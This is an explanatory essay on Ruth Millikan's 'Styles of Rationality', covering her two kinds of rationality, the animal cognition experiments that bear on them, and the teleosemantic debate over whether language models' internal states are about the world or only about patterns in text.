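# Ruth Millikan's "Styles of Rationality" and whether language models reason or merely track

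## Millikan's essay and the rationality she grants to animals

"Styles of Rationality" is a 2006 essay by the American philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan. She distinguishes two abilities that could each be called rationality. One is trying out possible actions in perception before acting, which she thinks many animals can do. The other is noticing contradictions among representations of facts beyond perception and correcting one's thought, which perhaps only humans can do. The essay is about animals, but the distinction bears on a later dispute over whether language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, reason about what their sentences describe or merely follow patterns in text. A language model is a large neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Developers train it on an enormous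 body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers so that its predictions come closer to the words that actually follow. They then usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers or on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

Millikan took her doctorate at Yale in 1969 and spent most of her career at the University of Connecticut, as her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) records. She wrote the essay for a conference on rational animals, and it became the fourth chapter of *Rational Animals?*, a volume that Susan Hurley and Matthew Nudds edited. The editors' introduction, *The questions of animal rationality* (2006), raises the possibility that animal behaviour is rational in some sense that does not require classical reasoning on the human model. The organisers had billed Millikan's session as a "brainstorming" one, and she took them at their word, promising only "the softest sort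 of intuitive evidence". Two philosophers have since gone through her argument closely. Alison Springle quotes it at length in her *Commentary on Ruth Millikan's 'The Origin of Declarative Thought'*, and Mariela Aguilera, writing in Spanish, expounds it and then objects to it in *¿Qué animales son racionales?*

### Representations that guide action

The essay draws on teleosemantics, the theory that what a representation is about depends on what selection shaped it, and the systems that make and use it, to do. The theory's basic notion is the proper function, which Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, call the unifying thread of Millikan's work. Her *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) defines it by history. Roughly, a thing has a function if it is a copy of earlier things that performed that function and exists partly because they did. It can also inherit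 a function from the device that produced it. Either way, a thing can have a function it is unable to perform, as a diseased heart has the function of pumping, and this is how the theory allows for false representations.

In *Some Different Ways to Think*, an undated draft apparently from the late 1990s that a blog reposted in 2008, Millikan applies the idea to very simple animals. A passing fly produces a signal in a frog's optic nerve. The signal corresponds to the time and angle at which the fly passes, and the frog's tongue snaps at that angle. The signal is about a fly in that place because the snap feeds the frog, in the way that selection favoured, only when a fly is there. Even if the signal were wrong most of the time, it would still be about flies if its successes explained why frogs have it.

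The frog's signal is also what Millikan calls a pushmi-pullyu representation, after the two-headed animal in Hugh Lofting's Doctor Dolittle stories. Such a representation both describes how things are and directs a response to them. The abstract of *Pushmi-pullyu Representations* (Millikan 1995) opens with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list, which can do either job separately. When the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the list if it is an inventory, and in the bag if it is a shopping list. Millikan argues that pushmi-pullyu representations are more primitive than pure descriptions or pure directives, and are not just the two added together. The frog can act on its signal directly, whereas a creature with separate descriptions and directives needs practical inference, which guides action by combining a representation of how things are with a goal.

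The psychologist J. J. Gibson held that animals directly perceive possibilities for action, such as climbing a tree or hiding in a burrow, without first seeing a neutral object and then working out what to do with it. He called these possibilities affordances. Millikan adopts the idea, and her first kind of rationality operates on affordances.

### Reasoning as a search for a proof

Philosophers in Aristotle's tradition have usually modelled practical reason on the practical syllogism. In Aguilera's version, an agent aims at F, M is a good way to achieve F, and so the agent does M. A creature that reasons this way needs thoughts with parts that recur across premises, and some grasp of how the premises justify the action. If it is also true that only speech can give evidence of such thoughts, then only adult speakers are rational. Aguilera finds this model in Donald Davidson, John McDowell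 and Robert Brandom.

Millikan objects that the syllogism shows the finished product of reasoning and leaves out the work. In a passage that Springle quotes, she says the core of actual practical reasoning "is not like a proof but like a search for a proof". The reasoner starts from something she would like to do or to have done and tries to put together steps that would lead there, which is "largely a matter of trial and error". In geometry, for example, a written proof runs from premises to conclusion without a false step, but the person looking for it often starts from the conclusion and discards constructions that don't help. If the search is the reasoning, a creature might reason without being able to state, or even grasp, a justification for what it ends up doing.

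Millikan takes rationality to be the capacity for "trials and errors in one's head", before any outward action. Trial and error in outward behaviour, such as a rat's in a maze, is not enough. She takes the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who sorts creatures by how they arrive at their behaviour. Natural selection alone fixes what his Darwinian creatures do. Skinnerian creatures also learn from reward and punishment. Popperian creatures can try things out in their heads first, and Gregorian creatures learn from their culture as well. The name "Popperian" alludes to Karl Popper's remark that humans can let their hypotheses die in their stead. According to Aguilera, Millikan equates being rational with being Popperian, though she uses Dennett's term a little loosely.

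In the first kind of rationality, these trials take place, as the essay puts it, "on the level of perception, prior to cognition proper". The animal sees things to pick up, things to climb and places to hide, all in relation to its own body. It can explore several such possibilities before it moves. Millikan's earlier draft describes the simplest case, though chiefly with humans in mind. The creature looks ahead to what would happen if it acted on a possibility it perceives, then advances or withdraws according to the outcome it expects. It doesn't need to judge the properties of a burrow to do this. Whether it has recognised a burrow correctly is also a practical matter. In Aguilera's example, a hare has recognised a hiding place properly because hiding there kept a predator from catching it.

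### The rat pup and the bee

The draft also shows how an animal might acquire the ingredients of such reasoning one at a time. It starts with the frog, which cannot help responding to a fly even when it is full. For the first few days of its life, a rat pup similarly turns and sucks whenever a nipple touches its face, whether or not it is hungry. A few days later it does so only when hungry. Millikan interprets this change as the arrival of a second signal, so that separate signals begin to mark the goal and the opportunity. Hunger corresponds to a lack of nourishment and sets the goal of ending it, but the pup cannot feed if no nipple is there. The touch of a nipple signals an opportunity to feed, but the pup takes it only if hunger has primed the response.

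Now suppose that the pup is full and brushes against a nipple. Its nipple detector fires, but the pup does nothing. Millikan uses this case to explain Gibson's affordances, which had puzzled her because a mere possibility does not seem able to act on the senses. The pup's state is a pushmi-pullyu representation with the directive half on hold, and it would produce sucking if the pup were hungry. She proposes that perceiving an affordance is being in a state of this sort. The pup does not yet perceive a fact. It represents the nipple only as something to suck, not as one object among others in a world.

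Perceptions like these can form chains. A touch on the cheek makes a baby turn its head, which makes the baby more likely to feel the nipple at its mouth. An animal with enough branching chains, and some ability to learn new links from reward, could reach its goals from many starting points. Millikan still thinks it would be natural to say that such an animal did not think. It would have no record of how the things around it relate to one another.

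On Millikan's account, the honeybee does have such a record. An animal that remembered only the paths it had already travelled might find one that led home, but probably by a detour, since its memories would contain nothing about the ground between the paths. A map that places landmarks relative to one another makes short cuts possible. Millikan cites work from around 1990 by James and Carol Gould and by the psychologist Charles Gallistel as evidence that bees have such a map. According to this work, a bee carried by any route to any spot in its territory flies straight to the hive once it has its bearings.

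A bee cannot navigate by a map alone. It must also perceive where it is and match a place it sees, such as a tree, with a place on the map. Perception supplies the distance and direction from the bee to the tree, and the map supplies the distance and direction from the tree to the hive. Adding the two gives the way home. The tree serves as the middle term in a syllogism, which both premises share and which drops out of the conclusion. "Imagine that!" Millikan writes. "The bee making inferences!" Biologists have disputed whether bees navigate by such maps, but the point about the middle term holds for any creature that does.

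The bee's practical inference does not make it rational in the essay's sense. Aguilera counts bees among the simplest Popperian creatures, but Millikan puts them well below that level in her draft. Space has a fixed geometry, so a bee that knows where it is and where the hive is can fly off in the right direction without trying anything out. The possible results of actions have no such geometry. They keep branching, so an animal can find a way to its goal only by imagining one chain of events after another until one of them gets there. An animal that could do this, Millikan writes, "would be far removed from the bees". The pup illustrates perceiving an affordance, and the bee illustrates practical inference without language, but neither example includes the mental trials that define the first kind of rationality. The draft has no animal example of those trials as clear as these two.

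### Two meanings of "tracking"

Millikan uses "tracking" in a different sense from the question whether language models reason or "merely track". In *What's inside a thinking animal?*, a 2012 congress paper, she uses it to mean following the same thing as its appearance changes. An animal that follows an object with its eyes, head and body takes for granted that it is the same object throughout, and so learns how one thing looks from different distances and in different light. This skill contributes to a broader ability to recognise the same thing again through different signs of it, which Millikan calls a unicept. You and your dog Rover, for example, can both recognise your housemate Bret from the front or the back, near or far, standing or half hidden by a chair, and by voice through a wall. Without such abilities, an animal could not apply what it learned yesterday to what it meets today,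 and the bee could not match the tree it sees to the tree on its map.

In disputes about language models, "tracking" means following regularities without reasoning about what they concern. Millikan uses the word for something that both kinds of reasoning rely on, so she does not herself divide reasoning from mere tracking in this way. Her essay describes two abilities as at least akin to rationality, and she grants the first to animals that have no language and no grasp of contradiction. On her terms, then, showing that a language model lacks the second kind of rationality would not show that it has none.

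### Means and ends out of sight

Aguilera accepts Millikan's break with the syllogism but thinks she has drawn animal rationality too narrowly. Aguilera reads the essay as limiting animals' mental models to what they can perceive around them, so that present stimuli, such as a predator or a pang of hunger, govern what they do. She objects by drawing on the philosopher Elisabeth Camp's account of instrumental reasoning in *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009, then in press). For Camp, a creature reasons instrumentally when it cannot reach a goal directly and brings about some other state of affairs as a step towards it. The creature must represent this intermediate state, register that it does not yet obtain, and recognise that it would help. That recognition must be a spontaneous insight, rather than something the surroundings supply directly or the creature arrives at by conditioning or trial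 and error. Such reasoning does not require language, but it does require the creature to represent something that is not present.

Aguilera offers three cases, all involving chimpanzees. In West Africa, chimpanzees carry stones to Panda trees and use them as hammers to crack nuts, although they do not perceive the stone and the tree at the same time. In an experiment by Sarah Boysen and Gary Berntson, a chimpanzee chose between a dish of nuts and an empty one, and the experimenters gave whichever dish it pointed at to a second chimpanzee. Trial after trial, it kept pointing at the full dish and got no nuts. The experimenters then taught chimpanzees to connect numerals with quantities and had them choose between two numerals under the same rule. This time the chimpanzees learned to choose the smaller numeral and so get the larger pile. The researchers proposed that the sight of food had kept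 the animals from looking even a little way ahead, and that numerals did not have this effect.

The third case is an episode that the primatologist Frans de Waal recorded at Arnhem zoo. Two mothers, Jimmie and Tepel, were sitting in the shade when their young began to fight. Tepel woke Mama, the oldest female, by poking her in the ribs, and pointed to the quarrel. Mama took one threatening step, waved an arm and barked. The fight stopped, and Mama went back to sleep. When Tepel acted, she could not yet perceive the peace she apparently wanted or Mama's intervention. Aguilera adds that the two mothers responded differently to the same quarrel, which is evidence against the fixed link between description and response that pushmi-pullyu representations have.

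Some of these cases are stronger evidence than others. The chimpanzees in the numeral experiment learned their choices through repeated, rewarded trials, and Camp's definition rules out learning by reward. The Arnhem episode is a single observation, and Tepel may have seen Mama stop fights before, as Aguilera in effect allows. The stones are better evidence for the modest claim that something in the chimpanzee stands for a tree or a meal it cannot see. They are weaker evidence of insight, since nut-cracking could be a habit each animal acquired slowly.

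Aguilera also concludes that if rationality includes instrumental reasoning, Millikan can no longer define it entirely as a search by trial and error. This part of the objection is less persuasive. Camp mentions trial and error alongside operant conditioning, which suggests trials in overt behaviour, and an insight that looks spontaneous from outside could well be the end of a search in the head. Millikan's own bee already represents absent things, because its map includes the hive when the hive is out of view. The objection damages the claim that animal reasoning stays within perception, but it does not affect the second kind of rationality, since Aguilera does not think that instrumental reasoning needs thoughts with propositional structure.

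In her own chapter in the volume, *Making sense of animals*, Hurley draws the limits of animal reason elsewhere. She argues that an animal can act for reasons of its own without general concepts, as long as it can try different means to one end and can make mistakes. Her explanation of mistakes draws partly on Millikan's account of functions. But the animal's reasons may hold only in certain contexts, so that it occupies "islands of practical rationality". Hurley suggests, only as a possibility, that a monkey could infer that A outranks C from seeing A dominate B and B dominate C, yet be unable to make the same inference about which tree has the most fruit. Her evidence that flexibility comes piecemeal includes experiments on rats that Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson discuss. Rats press a lever less once pressing stops producing food, but they keep approaching the place where food arrives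 even when approaching no longer helps. If experimenters make sugar unpleasant by pairing it with nausea, the pattern reverses. The rats approach less at once, but they press the lever less only after they have encountered the sugar again.

This explanation fits the numeral experiment better than the idea that perception sets the limit. The chimpanzees could act on a reason when numerals stood for the food, but not when the food itself lay in front of them.

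In her later texts, Millikan partly agrees with Aguilera, though not consistently. In the 2012 paper she concedes most of the point. She holds that higher animals represent goals and move towards them much as people do in everyday life, knowing in outline which step leads to which and letting affordances guide the details. Humans plan much further ahead and sometimes attempt quite novel things, but she suspects that this separates them from other animals only by a "(very considerable) degree". In the same paper she also cites the psychologist Merlin Donald's summary of the research on signing apes, according to which they sign only when the prompt and the reward are present or very close.

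By 2025 Millikan seems less willing to grant that animals are rational. In *The Origin of Declarative Thought*, she suggests that only prior experience and the current perception of affordances guide a mouse, and that animal knowledge "might all be just knowing how". A chimpanzee with a stone in its hand and the tree out of sight is not obviously a counterexample, if knowing how can include knowing what to fetch, but Millikan does not discuss that case in the post. When Springle brought up the 2006 essay in response, Millikan answered in *Reply to Alison Springle* that she had written it long before she had the notion of a unicept. She said she "would have to think through" again whether animals are rational in any sense, taking care not to let it become a question about words.

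## Subject-predicate thought and the use of contradiction

Millikan's argument about the second kind of rationality begins with the problem of how any thinker can tell whether it is recognising the same thing again. Having a thought about Bret does not guarantee that you have the right person. In her 1998 lecture *How We Make Our Ideas Clear*, Millikan describes three ways in which a concept can fail. It can be empty, like the old idea of a "bilious" temperament, which corresponded to no real property. It can be redundant, when someone has two concepts of one thing without realising it. Or it can be equivocal, when someone confuses two things under one concept, as Millikan admits she does every semester with the new students in her class. A thinker can compare a thought only with other thoughts, not with its object, so these faults have to show in some other way.

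An animal's ability to tell things apart shows in how it acts. The dog Rover needs to handle cats and rabbits differently, because a cat may run up a tree or turn and scratch him, while a rabbit may dive into the brush. If he has learned to deal with both, that is evidence he can tell them apart. Natural selection can test such abilities in the same way over many generations. In *What's inside a thinking animal?*, Millikan calls abilities that pass this kind of test practical unicepts. They cover only what an animal must take account of while acting.

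Humans also collect facts without knowing of any practical use for them, such as what Napoleon did after Elba, who won the last Boston marathon and whether anyone can square the circle. Millikan calls these dead facts. Someone who has confused two emperors may never do anything that reveals the mistake. Millikan's earlier draft makes a similar point about generalising. An animal that generalises too freely about what to do wastes time and energy, and this leads it to change its behaviour. A person who generalises too freely about remote facts faces no comparable check. To have reliable concepts of such things, people need a test they can apply without having to act on them.

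### Agreement between methods

Millikan answers that people can reach the same judgment in several different ways and check whether the results agree. If an object is square and you are recognising it correctly, it should look square from different positions, feel square, fit a carpenter's square and have equal diagonals. She calls abilities that people form and test in this way theoretical unicepts, and she thinks only humans have them.

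Millikan's example from science is measuring a melting point. Suppose a chemist repeatedly melts what she takes to be the same substance, measuring the temperature with an alcohol thermometer, a mercury thermometer, a gas thermometer and a strip of two metals that bends as it warms. If all four give the same melting point, that is evidence that she is probably recognising one real substance each time and that all the instruments are probably measuring one real quantity. Their agreement would be hard to explain if she had been mixing up two substances, or if temperature were as unreal as "caloric pressure".

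Millikan agrees with the philosopher W. V. Quine that experience tests our concepts, but she thinks the test can be much more local. Quine held that statements about the world are tested against experience together, not one by one, so testing the concept of temperature would mean testing a great deal of physics too. On this view, one might object that the chemist trusts her instruments only because she accepts a theory of heat. A theory may explain how somebody came to invent a thermometer, but the evidence that the thermometer is accurate is that it agrees with other thermometers, and it would still agree with them if the theory turned out to be false. Most people who buy a thermometer don't know how it works, and Millikan thinks their concept of temperature is as well grounded as a scientist's.

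This reply seems right, but it depends on the methods being independent. Four thermometers calibrated against the same faulty standard would agree and still be wrong. Millikan does ask for independent methods, but she says little about how a thinker could tell that the methods are independent, and in hard cases it may take some theory to find out.

### Contraries and negation

Agreement between methods is evidence only if they could have disagreed. When two thermometers in the same bath read 40 and 50 degrees, at least one must be wrong. But a creature that registers both readings will notice the problem only if it treats them as contraries, which are representations that cannot both be true.

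In the lecture, Millikan imagines feeling an apple in the dark. You may know that it is an apple, and even which apple it is, but you cannot feel its colour, so you observe neither that it is red nor that it is not red. To judge that it is not red, you have to be able to see that it has a contrary colour, such as green. You must also be able to tell its being grey from its merely being in shadow. Papineau (2002), explaining Millikan's theory, connects this with the difference between properties, which exclude one another, and the things that have them, such as Bret, which have no contraries. This is why a thought that can conflict with another needs one part that picks out a thing and another part that attributes a property to it and can be negated.

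The honeybee's dance has neither subject-predicate structure nor negation. It represents where there is nectar, and in the draft Millikan considers what a bee could change about it. Different dances give different locations, but always of nectar, and always relative to the hive and the sun. No dance represents where nectar is absent. If one bee dances for the north meadow and another for the south, the dances do not conflict, since there may be nectar in both. If no bee dances for the north meadow, that does not mean there is no nectar there. A dance can still be wrong, but the error shows only when bees follow it and find nothing.

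Millikan's other main example in the draft is a wound. Somebody put birchbalm on it yesterday and infers that it will be closed today, but when he looks, it is open. Millikan thinks it takes several steps for him to observe that his prediction was false. Not seeing that the wound is closed is not enough, since that would also be true if he were looking out of the window. He has to see that it is open. Even then he might have both representations, "closed" from the inference and "open" from his eyes, without either affecting the other. For him to recognise that they are contraries, the clash has to lead him to correct whatever produced the mistake, perhaps his belief about what birchbalm does.

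Millikan distinguishes having beliefs that contradict each other from recognising that they do. Oedipus, whom she mentions in the draft for a slightly different purpose, illustrates the difference. He might have believed that his mother was in Corinth and that Jocasta was beside him in Thebes. These beliefs could not both be true, because Jocasta was his mother, but he could not notice the conflict while he thought of her as two women. A thinker can notice a contradiction only if she recognises that both judgments concern the same thing, and contradictions help to test this ability.

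A summary of what the second kind of rationality requires, in words that are not Millikan's, has three parts:

1. The thinker's representations have a subject and a predicate, each of which can be replaced while the other stays the same.
2. The predicate can be negated.
3. When representations contradict each other, the thinker corrects its ways of recognising things.

Millikan's texts differ slightly on negation. The draft treats it as a further step beyond contraries. "The wound is not closed" means that some contrary of "closed" is true of the wound, without specifying which. A creature might therefore notice that "open" is incompatible with "closed" and still have no general way of thinking "not". By 2012, Millikan had included negation in her definition of propositional structure.

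The third part is the most important to the argument and the most speculative. In *Millikan's Consistency Testers and the Cultural Evolution of Concepts*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea presents it as the hypothesis that people have mechanisms for checking whether judgments reached by different routes agree. On this hypothesis, when two judgments conflict, the thinker becomes less inclined to apply the same concepts in the same ways again. Shea describes what would follow if humans have such a capacity, but does not treat it as established that they do.

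The correction need not involve reflection. A thinker can improve her concepts in response to contradictions without being able to justify those concepts, or even having a concept of thought. In the lecture, Millikan compares making one's ideas clear to focusing one's eyes, which people do without making judgments about their eyes.

A contradiction also does not show which judgment to give up, so the thinker has to look for further agreement to find out. Millikan discusses a story by her teacher Wilfrid Sellars about a shopkeeper, John, who has just installed electric lights. A necktie looks green to him in the shop and blue outside. His friend Jim tells him that neckties don't change colour when people carry them about, but John wonders whether electricity might change the colour and daylight change it back. Millikan finds Jim's argument rather weak. She answers instead that if the necktie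 really changed, there should be some other way to observe the change, and presumably there is none. John should therefore adjust how he judges colours under electric light.

### Whether such thought depends on language

In 2012 Millikan thought that subject-predicate thought and the use of contradiction made humans different in kind from other animals. She was less impressed by differences in how they make inferences than by differences in how they form and test the concepts used in those inferences. She speculated that representations with subject, predicate and negation developed in humans together with language. With such representations, people could notice errors in identification as inconsistencies before acting on them.

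In 2025 Millikan approached the same difference through the work of the psychologist Herbert Terrace, who spent three years trying to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Terrace first announced that he had succeeded, but changed his mind after carefully reviewing his own films and those of other researchers. According to Millikan, he concluded that apes sign only to get a reward and that all their signs are imperatives. In his view, they fail to learn language because they cannot learn to use words to state facts, not because of grammar. Terrace's explanation is that humans are cooperative and share information readily. Millikan suggests the deeper cause is that humans at some point began to investigate how their surroundings work apart from their own needs, and only then had facts to share. On this view, declarative thought, which represents that something is the case,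 may have come before declarative speech.

Terrace's evidence does not support this suggestion very well, because it concerns how apes use signs that humans taught them using rewards. If thought can be declarative before speech is, an animal might know plain facts without ever stating one. The more Millikan separates thought from language, the less she can infer about what apes think from their failure to state facts.

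Springle asks Millikan which feature of human language makes the difference, since beavers and vervet monkeys communicate too. Springle finds three possible answers in the 2006 essay and is dissatisfied with two. One of those two is that human representations have contraries, while animal signals, such as alarm calls, do not. Springle says this only repeats that human thought has a certain logical form, without connecting the form to anything people do with language. The complaint is fair if the question is how the form arose. But Millikan does say that the form's purpose is to let people test their concepts without acting on them.

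Another answer is that only humans care about dead facts. Springle objects that animals also explore for things they may need later, and that these facts are not dead to people engaged in inquiry. Millikan's draft gives Springle some support. Millikan writes there that an animal that maps its territory will probably spend energy exploring with no particular practical goal in view, and she is willing to call this "theoretical activity". Millikan's defence is that animals explore in ways that suit the needs of their species. The bee's map, for instance, probably shows only landmarks and places of interest. This makes the contrast one of degree, but the main argument still holds because it depends on whether action tests a belief. A historian's belief about Napoleon may be useful to other historians even though no action has tested it.

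Springle prefers the remaining answer, which is that the special features of human language developed together with social practices. People teach children to speak correctly, hold one another to what they say, and ask for reasons. This is plausible as history, but as an account of what the second kind of rationality is, it conflicts with an argument in Millikan's 2012 paper. Donald Davidson held that people can confirm their ways of recognising things only through agreement with other speakers. Millikan replies that a person can also agree or disagree with herself, and that believing what others say is just one more method of reaching a judgment. The chemist with four thermometers can check their readings against one another without a colleague, although she depended on other people to make the thermometers.

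In her reply to Springle, Millikan gives up part of her earlier position. She is no longer sure of "any argument requiring language" to come before or with declarative thought, although she thinks language helps enormously. If language is not required, animals without it might have the second kind of rationality, and only experiments could show whether they do.

### Chimpanzees and conflicting evidence

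The most relevant experiments are in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025), which tested whether chimpanzees change their minds about where food is when they get conflicting evidence. According to ScienceAlert, the team ran five experiments at the Ngamba Island Chimpanzee Sanctuary in Uganda. In each, one box held a piece of apple, and the chimpanzee chose a box based on clues. Seeing a person put the apple in, or seeing it through a clear side of the box, was strong evidence, while a rattle or a few crumbs was weak evidence. The simplest experiments used two boxes.

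The chimpanzees kept their first belief when the evidence for the alternative was weaker and revised it when that evidence was stronger, which matched a formal model of rational belief revision. *Study Finds Chimpanzees Revise Beliefs When Stronger Evidence Emerges*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that there were 20 chimpanzees, that their choices fitted the evidence in about 80 percent of trials, and that roughly 18 of them showed this pattern. Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that the animals explicitly represented the evidence, weighed it and reflected on it.

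The study counts against the idea that animals correct themselves only through success or failure in action. These chimpanzees changed their choices because of new evidence, not because they had opened a box and found it empty. A chimpanzee that changes its choice after hearing a rattle in one box and seeing an apple go into another comes fairly close to the second kind of rationality as Millikan defined it in 2006.

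It is less clear that the chimpanzee recognises a contradiction. "There is apple in the left box" and "there is apple in the right box" are contraries only for an animal that assumes there is just one piece. Without that assumption, both could be true, as with the two bee dances. An animal that just went to the box with the better evidence would make the same choices. The results do count against cruder explanations. For example, a chimpanzee that always followed the latest clue would have switched even when that clue was weaker. But an animal can compare the strength of two clues without representing what they indicate as incompatible.

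An earlier study offers better evidence that chimpanzees treat hiding places as alternatives. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees choose one of two cups and then offered them a smaller but certain reward instead. The chimpanzees accepted the smaller reward more often when they had not been able to see where the food went. They also adjusted their choices when the experimenters gave them information about the cup they had not chosen. Jones and Call conclude that an animal does not need language to reason that the food is in one of two cups, is not in this one, and so is in the other. A simpler explanation is that the chimpanzee keeps two possible locations in mind and eliminates one. Even that would give it something like contraries for the location of food, which is more than Millikan allows the bee, but it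 would not show that the chimpanzee can negate whatever it can think.

Descriptions of such experiments can make this last step look easier than it is. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*, a paper on human adults, describes what happens when someone points an animal to the wrong place. The animal should replace its belief that the reward is there with the belief that it is "not" there. But the "not" is part of an English sentence. Millikan warns in her draft that reporting what an animal represents in a sentence of our own leaves open whether the representation has the same parts as the sentence.

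The third part of the criterion is harder to satisfy. The man with the wound has to change his mind about birchbalm as well as about the wound. Similarly, an animal misled by a clue would have to become more careful about that kind of clue or about whoever gave it. Blakey and colleagues (2025), in *Nonverbal Rationality?*, tested something close to this with two-year-old children, dogs and pigs. Their subjects watched two people indicate where a reward was. One was always right, and the other was right only half the time. Subjects who had learned that the second person was unreliable should have trusted that person less when both began to use a new signal. Neither the children nor the animals singled out the unreliable person. The paper on adults reports that they do respond selectively, depending on how strong the counter-evidence is. Two-year-olds have already begun to talk, so if these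 results hold up, having some language is not enough for this kind of correction.

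## The case that language models only track patterns in text

One can doubt whether a chimpanzee has anything like a subject, a predicate or a "not" in its head. A language model can write all three, so the doubt is instead whether anything behind its sentences is about wounds, apples or Napoleon, or only about how people use those words. Millikan does not seem to have written about language models, and the philosophers who bring her into this dispute use her theory of content, not "Styles of Rationality". Applying the essay to language models therefore goes beyond anything she or they are known to have said.

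Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that some people credit the models with human-like linguistic and cognitive capacities, while others attribute their success to shallow pattern matching. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that the models generate text stochastically and that the result only resembles abductive reasoning, which means inferring the best explanation of some evidence. A system trained on the writing of people who reason would produce that resemblance whether or not it reasoned itself, so fluent argument is weak evidence of reasoning. Sceptics can draw a more specific argument from teleosemantics.

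### What training selected for

To apply Millikan's account of the frog to a language model, we have to ask what made the model's internal states successful. In pre-training, the first stage of training, success means predicting the next word, with no added reward for truth. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, but if a myth is common in the training text, a model that predicts the myth does better than one that predicts the correction.

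*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues for the sceptical view that the states of a pretrained model represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning which words appear together and how often. On this view, further training, called fine-tuning, redirects those states toward the beliefs people express in text and in their ratings of answers.

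In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory reaches a similar conclusion about a much simpler system. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word. Umeå University's announcement of a talk with the same title identifies the algorithm as Word2Vec, from 2013, which learns embeddings by predicting which words occur near one another. Mallory argues that these embeddings are pushmi-pullyu representations whose descriptive half concerns the contexts in which words appear. On this view, the embedding of "wound" describes the contexts in which that word appears, not injuries. Mallory also argues that transformations between embeddings correspond to transformations of what they represent, much as in the bee's dance.

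A system with only a record of the contexts in which words appear would have trouble noticing contraries. People write "open" and "closed" about the same wounds, doors and shops, so such a record makes the two words look alike when they should look incompatible. Word2Vec gives each word one fixed embedding, but a modern language model only starts from such a list. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), many further layers then rework each embedding based on the surrounding words. Mallory's analysis does not show what those later layers represent.

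The main reply comes from Coelho Mollo and Millière's *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023, revised and published in a journal in 2026). They set two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and selection must have favoured the state because it carried that information. They think text satisfies the first condition because its writers live in the world and describe it. Most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, because others have told them about it.

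On the second condition, Goldstein and Levinstein compare training with natural selection, since both keep whatever improves performance. Mutations are random, while training adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that reduces its errors. They think this difference does not matter, because both processes determine what counts as success.

The sceptics can accept nearly all of this, including that training is a selection process and that text carries information about the world. The disagreement is about which information explains why training kept a given state. Suppose a state inside a model correlates both with Paris being the capital of France and with the word "Paris" following "the capital of France is", so that it carries information about the city and about the words. The state represents the city if training kept it because of what it indicated about the city, and a pattern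 in text if training kept it because of what it indicated about the words.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish the immediate function that pre-training gives a model, predicting the next word, from further functions the model may serve by doing so. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network of limited size predicts better if it represents the situation and derives the wording from it than if it memorises wordings. Their clearest example is a model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello, which developed an internal record of the board. They claim this only for limited domains. Goldstein and Levinstein also admit that the rules of Othello are rather like a grammar that permits some moves and forbids others, so a sceptic can treat the board as one more pattern in the transcripts.

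Millikan's version of the theory seems to favour the sceptics on pre-training. She asks what had to be present for the frog's snap to succeed. A language model's prediction succeeds as long as the predicted word comes next, even if the text is false. The world helps to explain that success only where the text follows the world closely, as a record of legal moves follows the board.

Defenders have a better argument based on fine-tuning. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that because raters reward accurate answers, training preserves states that help the model get the facts right. Sceptics reply that raters can only reward what they believe. Suppose a rater wrongly believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and rewards a model for agreeing. Defenders would say that the model has misrepresented the world, because its function was to be accurate and it can have that function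 while often failing at it, whereas sceptics would say that it has done exactly what training selected for.

The sceptics look right about that single reward, but it is less clear what to conclude about training as a whole, in which raters are mostly right. Philosophers have not settled a parallel question about toads. Goldstein and Levinstein report Karen Neander's view that a toad's signal represents small, dark, moving objects, because those trigger it, whereas on Millikan's account the signal represents the prey.

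The objection about raters is much weaker when a computer checks the result. If a program passes its tests, or a proof checker accepts a proof, the reward does not depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. But these successes involve programs and proofs, not wounds or emperors. When the computer checks an answer by comparing it with a stored one, the reward again depends on human belief, because a person wrote the stored answer.

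Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to applying teleosemantics to language models. Cojocariu argues that the theory became credible as an account of creatures without language, whose functions, such as feeding and fleeing, connect them directly with their surroundings, whereas a language model's selection history connects with the world through human raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a blog post about the published paper, note that people also rely on indirect connections, but concede that a model's complete dependence on them makes it substantially different from the biological case.

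Another proposal would make the dispute over history unnecessary. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that the function of an AI system comes from what people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has that function even if its training rewarded something else. The function of a part of the network is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function, even if nobody knows how the part works. Roman builders knew nothing of the minerals that made their concrete durable in seawater, but on this view the minerals still had a function. The proposal helps engineers who want to know why a model fails at its current task, but it is less helpful for the original question of whether the model's states are about anything apart from what people make of them.

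Arguments from a model's history are also limited in what they can show. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model that happens to have the same internal numbers as a trained one. They accept that its states would represent nothing, although even brief further training would begin to change that. Yet the two models would respond identically to every sentence, including every pair of sentences that conflict. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) prefers Shea's theory of representation partly because it relaxes many of the evolutionary commitments of older versions. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* denies that a system's states must be directed at the world for the system to understand, so its scepticism about representation does not extend to understanding.

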